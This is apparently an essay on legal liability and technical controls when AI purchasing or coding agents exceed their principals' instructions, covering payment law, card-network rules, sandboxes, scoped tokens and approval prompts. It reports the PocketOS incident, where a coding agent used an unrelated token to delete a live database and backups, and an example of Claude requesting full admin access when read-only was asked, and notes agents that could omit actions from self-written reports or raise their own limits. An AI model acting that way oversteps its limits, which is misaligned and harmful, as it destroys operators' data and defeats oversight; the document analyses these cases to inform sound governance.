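Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs most bank transfers by businesses. Section 4A-202 lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, an order that passes the procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized", provided the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

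The official comment, printed by the South Carolina Legislature with its version of the Code, explains why the drafters moved away from agency law. A bank that receives an electronic order sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it or what authority they had. The drafters concluded that "Common law concepts of authority of agent to bind principal are not helpful" because the bank relies on an agreed procedure for testing the message, not on any particular person. If there is no agreed procedure, whether the customer must pay still depends on agency law. Judges decide whether a procedure was commercially reasonable, taking into account the size of the customer's payments and what the bank could afford.

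This reasoning fits AI agents unusually well. If the bakery gives its agent everything needed to pass the bank's test, and the agent sends $1,500 to a kitchen supplier, the bakery must bear the payment and the bank does not have to work out what "ingredients" meant.

Section 4A-203 has a narrow exception that would spare the bakery the loss if it proved that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with its payments or someone who got access through the bakery. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, if access leaked through the bakery, it does not matter whether the bakery was at fault. Arguing that an AI agent is not a "person" under the section probably would not help the bakery, because the owner who gave the agent the bakery's login caused the order at least indirectly.

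Article 4A does, however, enforce limits that a customer has shared with its bank. A bank that relies on the security procedure to enforce an order must also have followed any recorded instruction restricting the payments it may accept, provided it had a reasonable chance to act on the instruction and the instruction did not conflict with their agreement. A $2,000 ceiling would not have stopped the payment for the mixer, but an instruction to pay only five named mills would have. If the bank ignored that instruction and paid the kitchen supplier, it could not rely on the security procedure and would have to show that agency law bound the bakery.

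A separate rule covers errors, such as when an agent loses its connection and pays the same invoice twice. The customer can avoid paying for the error if the customer followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors, the bank did not, and the procedure would have caught the error.

The table shows the customer's likely loss on the $1,500 mixer. It assumes that the customer does not keep the mixer and, for the transfer, that the bank followed a reasonable procedure.

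| Payment method | A thief paid | A trusted person exceeded instructions | An AI agent exceeded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business credit card | Up to $50 | $1,500 | Probably $1,500 |
| Personal debit card | Up to $50 if reported promptly, otherwise $500 or more | $1,500 | Probably $1,500 |
| Business bank transfer | $1,500, unless the thief's access did not come through the customer | $1,500, unless the bank ignored a recorded limit | Probably $1,500, with the same exception |

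### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payer who lost a card may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, or the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For most online purchases, a UK payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

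So who pays depends largely on whether a person who lets an AI agent use the agreed login has consented to a purchase they had forbidden. The bank can argue that the order arrived in the agreed form, and the customer can reply that they agreed only to groceries, not to a mixer. Under both laws, a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent, but the bank's argument is stronger if its terms treat every properly authenticated order as the customer's own.

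EU law avoids much of this difficulty by requiring payers to authenticate most online payments with an approval tied to a specific amount and payee. A person who approves "€1,500 to Kitchen Supplies" on a phone can hardly deny consenting to it. An agent working alone cannot easily meet this requirement. FBT Gibbons notes that it cannot receive a code by text message, so the payment may time out. To authenticate payments that agents initiate, Visa promotes passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device.

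Another rule comes closer to addressing scope. Under Article 76 of the directive and regulation 79 in the UK, a payer has eight weeks to reclaim some authorised payments made through the seller, such as a car-hire firm's later charge to a card. The rule applies only if the payer did not agree to an exact amount and the charge exceeds what they could reasonably have expected given their past spending and the circumstances. Someone whose agent usually spends €100 on groceries might recover a €1,500 charge. But the rule concerns only the amount, so it would not help if the agent spent €100 on shoes instead.

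In Britain, section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects credit card customers when another person uses their credit, unless that person was acting, or counts as acting, as the customer's agent. Like Regulation Z, the rule therefore depends on agency law, and it is equally unclear how a court would apply "another person" to software.

### What the card networks have changed

Card networks can act faster than legislators because banks and merchants must accept their rules to take part. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer such payments to register with it, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Visa says it also runs a separate programme in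 which banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants.

Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention AI agents in April, according to FBT Gibbons, although the company had launched Agent Pay, a product for such agents. By September both networks had released tools for managing the risks of AI agents. They were also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

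Visa's rules put duties on the company that turns a user's instruction into a payment, which is usually better placed than the shop or the bank to know what the user asked for. But the rules do not by themselves entitle the user to compensation, and Goodwin notes that a provider that follows them can still face a customer's claim that its agent exceeded its authority. American Express has gone further by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, though the value of that promise depends on what counts as an error.

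Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all of its user's stated preferences but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. According to FBT Gibbons, chargebacks (refunds that card networks can force on merchants) may offer no clear way to resolve such a dispute.

American regulators have not settled the question either. In August 2025 the CFPB began reconsidering who may access financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether such a representative should owe the consumer fiduciary duties. FBT Gibbons observes that this would not decide who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers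 should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. As with a deployer's liability generally, holding the provider liable is easier to justify when the software exceeded a recorded limit than when the instruction was vague.

An agent can also pay by methods that card rules don't cover. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent can pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. These payments settle immediately, and the protocol gives consumers no right to a chargeback. Someone whose agent buys the mixer this way must try to recover the $1,500 from the seller or the agent's provider.

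### Which rule suits whom

Of the three American models, Article 4A is the best for businesses. The bakery can give its bank a list of payees, and the bank then knows exactly what to check. Neither has to reconstruct what an AI agent understood. But a small bakery has to accept whatever procedure its bank offers. Judges could reduce this problem by holding that a commercially reasonable procedure for customers known to use AI agents includes the option to limit amounts and payees.

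Article 4A would be harsh if applied to consumers unchanged, because a person who knows little about security would bear the loss from every unauthorized payment that passed the bank's test. The debit card rule is no better, since it makes consumers pay in full until they send a notice, which will usually come too late. The credit card rule's $50 cap is the most useful protection for consumers, but apparent authority normally prevents them from relying on it when they trusted the agent with the card.

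A better consumer rule would combine the cap with Article 4A's treatment of recorded limits. Suppose the owner sets a $200 limit per purchase in the card issuer's app, and the issuer approves the $1,500 mixer anyway. The owner would return the mixer and owe at most $50, and the issuer would bear the rest unless it could recover it from the agent's provider. A merchant that acted honestly would keep its payment. If the owner had set no limit and had only told the agent to buy groceries, the owner would have to pay for the mixer and then claim against the provider.

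Issuers might respond by offering no limits, because they could not lose money over a limit they never offered. The law would therefore have to require at least a per-purchase limit and a daily limit on any card that an issuer lets an AI agent use.

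## Technical permissions and sandboxes compared with legal limits

A card issuer can stop an unwanted purchase only when the payment request reaches it. The bakery can restrict its purchasing agent much earlier, because the agent can act only through other software, and the bakery can choose what that software does.

### How software restricts an agent

A language model produces only text. To order flour, it writes a request in a fixed format, which an ordinary program can either send to the mill's website or reject. Desai and Riedl explain that the model must also be told which tools it has. Hidden instructions list the tools and the information each one needs, such as a city and a temperature unit for a weather service. If the list contains only "check price" and "place order", the agent has no ready way to send an email. But leaving a tool off the list does little to limit the agent if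 it can type commands into the computer's terminal, which can run almost any program on the machine.

A sandbox is a firmer limit. It is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and tools a program can reach. The bakery could run its agent in a sandbox that holds only price lists and stock records and connects only to five mills' websites. The agent could not then open the owner's mailbox or the bank's website, even if it tried. According to Blycha and colleagues, a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026 keeps each agent in a sandbox enforced by the core of the operating system, and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Isolation sometimes fails, so a careful operator adds other limits.

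The mill also has to accept the agent's orders. An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that the sender may do certain things. The token's scope sets what those things are, and the token stops working at its expiry time. The bakery's token might let its holder see prices and place orders until 6 p.m., whereas a password usually gives access to the whole account until somebody changes it. Most tokens work for anyone who has them, so the bakery must be careful where it stores them.

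Suppose the agent asks a helper program to compare prices. The helper doesn't need a token that can place orders. Some kinds of token let a holder narrow them but never widen them. The agent adds a condition, "prices only", and computes a new signature from the old one:

new signature = *f*(old signature, "prices only")

The helper receives the condition and the new signature, but not the old signature. To remove the condition, the helper would have to work backwards to the old signature, and *f* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mill knows the secret behind the original token, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. The helper can add a condition of its own, such as "until noon", before passing the token on.

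Other limits apply to individual orders. An allow-list names the permitted suppliers or products, and the software rejects all others. A spending cap sets a maximum price. An approval prompt makes the program wait until a person agrees. Revocation is an instruction to the mill to refuse the token in future, but it does not recall orders the mill has already accepted.

A log records what the agent did. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so later changing or removing an entry breaks the chain. Blycha and colleagues point out that an unbroken chain does not prove that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no gap. To ensure the log is complete, the bakery must send every outside action through a single program that records the action before carrying it out.

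### The bakery's rules as a policy

The bakery could combine these limits in a short permission policy:

```
Deny everything except the following.

Allow reading prices and stock levels.
Allow an order if:
    the supplier is one of the five named mills
    every product is on the ingredients list
    payment is due within 30 days
    the order costs no more than £2,000
    today's orders, including this one, cost no more than £4,000

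If an order breaks only a money limit, hold it for the owner.
The agent may let a helper read prices, but not place orders.
All permissions end at 6 p.m.
```

| What the agent orders | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| £3,000 of flour | Holds the order for the owner |
| A £1,500 mixer | Blocks it, because a mixer is not on the ingredients list |
| £1,900 of flour on 90 days' credit | Blocks it, if the software receives the payment period as a number |
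| Five £1,800 flour orders in one day | Allows two and holds three |

This is a good result for a dozen lines, but the agent could still place two £1,800 orders every day. In a five-day week it would spend £18,000, enough to buy flour for twelve weeks if the bakery uses £1,500 worth a week. A weekly cap of £3,000 would prevent this but would also delay a sensible purchase before Christmas. Each new cap covers only a pattern somebody has thought of.

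The policy cannot check why the agent is buying something. If a message persuades the agent to order £1,800 of flour for the café next door, the policy allows the order because the supplier, product and price are all acceptable. The policy also cannot check the combined effect of permitted actions. The agent may read stock levels and contact a mill about an order, but if it tells the mill that the bakery will run out of flour tomorrow, the mill has a reason to charge more.

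The policy also holds some orders that the owner would want. If the flour costs £1,990 and delivery costs £15, the policy holds the order because the total is £2,005. A human buyer could reasonably have assumed that the £2,000 limit applied only to the goods.

### Legal counterparts

Most of these devices resemble a legal rule, but none matches exactly.

| Device | Nearest legal counterpart | Where the match fails |
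|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A company's lack of capacity under *Ashbury* | A sandbox prevents the act, while *Ashbury* applied after the company had signed and paid |
| Token with a scope and expiry time | Written authority for a fixed period | A token usually works for whoever finds it |
| Token that a holder can only narrow | The rule that an agent cannot delegate more authority than it has | The helper may have narrow permissions and still be a poor choice for the job |
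| Allow-list | An objects clause | Software compares codes, while a judge can interpret words |
| Spending cap | A minor's pocket money | The cap does not show what the money is for |
| Approval prompt | A parent's or principal's consent | People often click without reading |
| Revocation | Ending an agent's authority | A token can stop working while outsiders still reasonably believe in the agent's authority |
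| Log | A human agent's duty to keep accounts | A log shows what happened, not whether the principal wanted it |

Technical and legal limits differ most in timing. If software blocks the £3,000 order, nobody has to collect flour or argue about a refund. By the time a court declares a contract void, goods and money may already have changed hands, in which case the court has to unwind the deal. If software had refused the councils' interest-rate swaps at the start, the banks would have lost only the chance to do that business.

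Blocking an order can also do harm. If the policy wrongly stops a delivery on Friday, the bakery may have no bread to sell on Saturday. Software also has to allow or block an order before anyone knows how it will turn out, usually based on only a few facts. A judge can hear from both sides, read months of correspondence and ask what the instruction was for. Software is therefore better suited to enforcing fixed numerical limits, and courts to resolving disputes about meaning and purpose.

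### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor's coding software running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a Railway token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the live data and appeared to remove the backups too.

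Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent found a long-lived token and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

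The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Even those narrower tokens were not limited to a single operation, so a token for changing domains in the live environment might still have been able to delete live data.

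#### What each doctrine would say

The agent had no actual authority to delete the volume, because nothing PocketOS had said or done suggested that it wanted the deletion. Leaving a token in a file was not an instruction to use it. The agent later quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule might not apply if read very literally, but the lack of a prohibition would not have given the agent authority.

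If a court applied the tool rule, the deletion would be PocketOS's own act, and the lack of authority would not matter. PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts with Railway and Cursor or on general law.

Railway could also argue apparent authority. PocketOS had created a token with access to the whole account, and Railway's system reasonably treated requests with that token as coming from PocketOS. The argument is weaker than usual because Railway itself created much of the appearance of authority. It designed the token and, by its own account, did not make clear how much access it gave.

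Payment law offers a better test. By analogy with Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a court could ask whether checking only for a valid token was a commercially reasonable way to authorize deleting a live database. PocketOS would have a strong argument that it wasn't, since Railway's own dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made there.

Ultra vires would not help, because a company has the capacity to delete its own data. Declaring the deletion void would not restore it either. A minor's right to cancel a contract suggests a more useful remedy, provided that the data still exist. Railway soon added such a remedy, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026), a week after the incident, that deletions requested by software would also remain reversible for 48 hours.

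This right to undo only requires the host to store the data for two more days. Unlike a right to cancel purchases, it does not let anyone speculate on prices at the other side's expense.

The written rules did not prevent the deletion, but ordinary limits could have, such as a narrower token, a sandbox that excluded the file containing the token, or a confirmation that the agent could not give itself. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

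### What a setting proves

A wide permission is only weak evidence that the agent was authorised to use all of it. People often accept default settings or grant more access than a task needs because the narrower option is hard to find. PocketOS's token allowed its agent to delete the database, but PocketOS did not want it to do so, just as the police department did not want Van Buren to sell licence-plate searches.

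A setting is better evidence if the principal chose it knowingly and for a particular purpose. If the bakery's owner raises the cap from £2,000 to £5,000 the day after winning a large wholesale contract, the agent can reasonably conclude that the owner will accept larger flour orders, but not that the owner wants a mixer.

Outsiders may be entitled to rely on a permission that the principal did not intend to give. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential can create apparent authority when it misstates what the principal granted. The answer should depend on who made the mistake. If the bakery's owner typed £5,000 instead of £2,000, the bakery should be bound. If an unrelated company issued the credential without the bakery's approval, the bakery made no representation to the mill.

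A narrow permission usually does not reduce what the bakery owes outsiders who cannot see it. If a fault lets the £3,000 order past a £2,000 cap, the mill is in the same position as if the bakery had set the limit only in an email.

The hidden cap may still help the bakery recover its loss from a software supplier that agreed to enforce the cap, because a dated record of the setting proves the cap existed before the order.

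### Whether clicking "approve" is ratification

An owner who approves an order before it goes out gives the agent actual authority, provided that a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the click as consent. This is not ratification, because there is not yet an unauthorised act to ratify. If the screen showed "Flour, £3,000" and the owner clicked "approve", the order is authorised even if the owner did not read the screen.

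If the owner clicks to approve an order after it has gone out, the click can ratify the order, but normally only if the owner knew the material facts. A click made without knowing those facts can therefore have more effect before the order goes out than after.

An approval covers only what the screen reasonably conveyed. Approving "Restock flour?" probably authorises the usual £1,500 order, but not one for £3,000. "Don't ask again" is harder to interpret. If the owner clicks it on a £1,500 flour order, the agent can reasonably place similar orders, but has little reason to think it may buy anything at any price.

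### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless.

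Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes alone do not explain why they became worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was making an automated check the default in place of most prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

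Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some terminal commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. According to Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

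Switching off approval prompts should not count as authorizing everything the agent does afterwards. A user who switches them off because they are tired of approving harmless commands has not asked the agent to delete a database. But the user has removed a safeguard, which may matter if someone else suffers a loss and a court considers whether the user took reasonable care.

How software asks for approval also affects how carefully people respond. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, but they also show the combined effect of several actions, which is hard to see in separate prompts. The bakery's owner might approve five £1,800 flour orders one at a time but reject a plan to spend £9,000 on flour. The bakery should therefore ask the owner to approve a weekly plan and any order outside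 it, rather than every order.

Desai and Riedl similarly suggest that an agent should explain what it has understood before it does anything irreversible. The user could then add a price limit or correct a mistake. An explanation is useful for this purpose even if it does not accurately describe how the model reached its decision, because the user can judge the proposed action.

An automated check can reduce the number of prompts, but its approval is not the owner's consent. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch. Because it compares the action with the request, the check comes closer to testing actual authority than a spending cap does. But if it had missed the mismatch, that would not have meant that the employee wanted to grant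 full control.

### Access and authority

Desai and Riedl argue that software architecture can discipline AI agents in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of human agents. A human agent obeys partly from fear of dismissal or a lawsuit, and can still hide a purchase from the principal. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter software, but a bank can make its system refuse a payment or send an alert every time. The alert is reliable only if a program outside the agent's control sends it, since an agent that writes its own reports can leave things out.

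In one hypothetical, an absent-minded historian named Marla asks an AI agent to find books on an obscure theory but sets no maximum price. The agent finds one for $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have driven up each other's prices, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. Marla's card company declines the purchase because it exceeds her credit limit.

The example shows that an agent's mistake has to pass through other companies' systems before it costs anyone money. But suppose the book costs $4,000 and Marla has $5,000 of credit left. The payment goes through, although she might have been willing to spend only $100. The card company set the credit limit to control its own risk, not to record what Marla wanted. Desai and Riedl also rely on alerts and chargebacks, but an alert may come too late, and a chargeback may fail if the seller delivered exactly what the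 agent ordered.

They expect banks and websites to exclude companies whose agents cause too many returns and disputes. That gives a large provider a strong reason to improve, but it does not help the first customers who lose money. Railway likewise added its 48-hour delay only after the deletion at PocketOS. The token was valid, so the system carried out the request as designed, because an interface blocks only what its owner has decided to refuse.

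Blycha and colleagues accept that an organisation's software can control which resources an agent may reach, but object that this "does not solve for the authority under which the AI agent acts". Suppose a junior employee at the bakery sets up a purchasing agent, gives it the company's login and enters a £10,000 limit. When the agent buys something within that limit, every check succeeds and the log accurately records a permitted purchase, but this does not show that the employee was allowed to choose the limit.

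AULA, a proposed system of registered agents and signed limits, would link the agent to a responsible person and to a document setting out the agent's authority. That would make the dispute easier to resolve, but somebody would still have to check who may sign for the bakery.

Desai and Riedl have the better argument about preventing losses. A £2,000 cap stops the £3,000 order before the mill does any work, while a lawsuit would begin only after the flour had arrived. But Blycha and colleagues are right that a technical check cannot supply authority that the person who configured it never had. The bakery therefore also needs to control who may change the policy. Only the owner should be able to raise a limit, and the log should record who changed it, when and why. The agent should not have permission to edit the policy, because it could use that permission to raise its own £2,000 limit.
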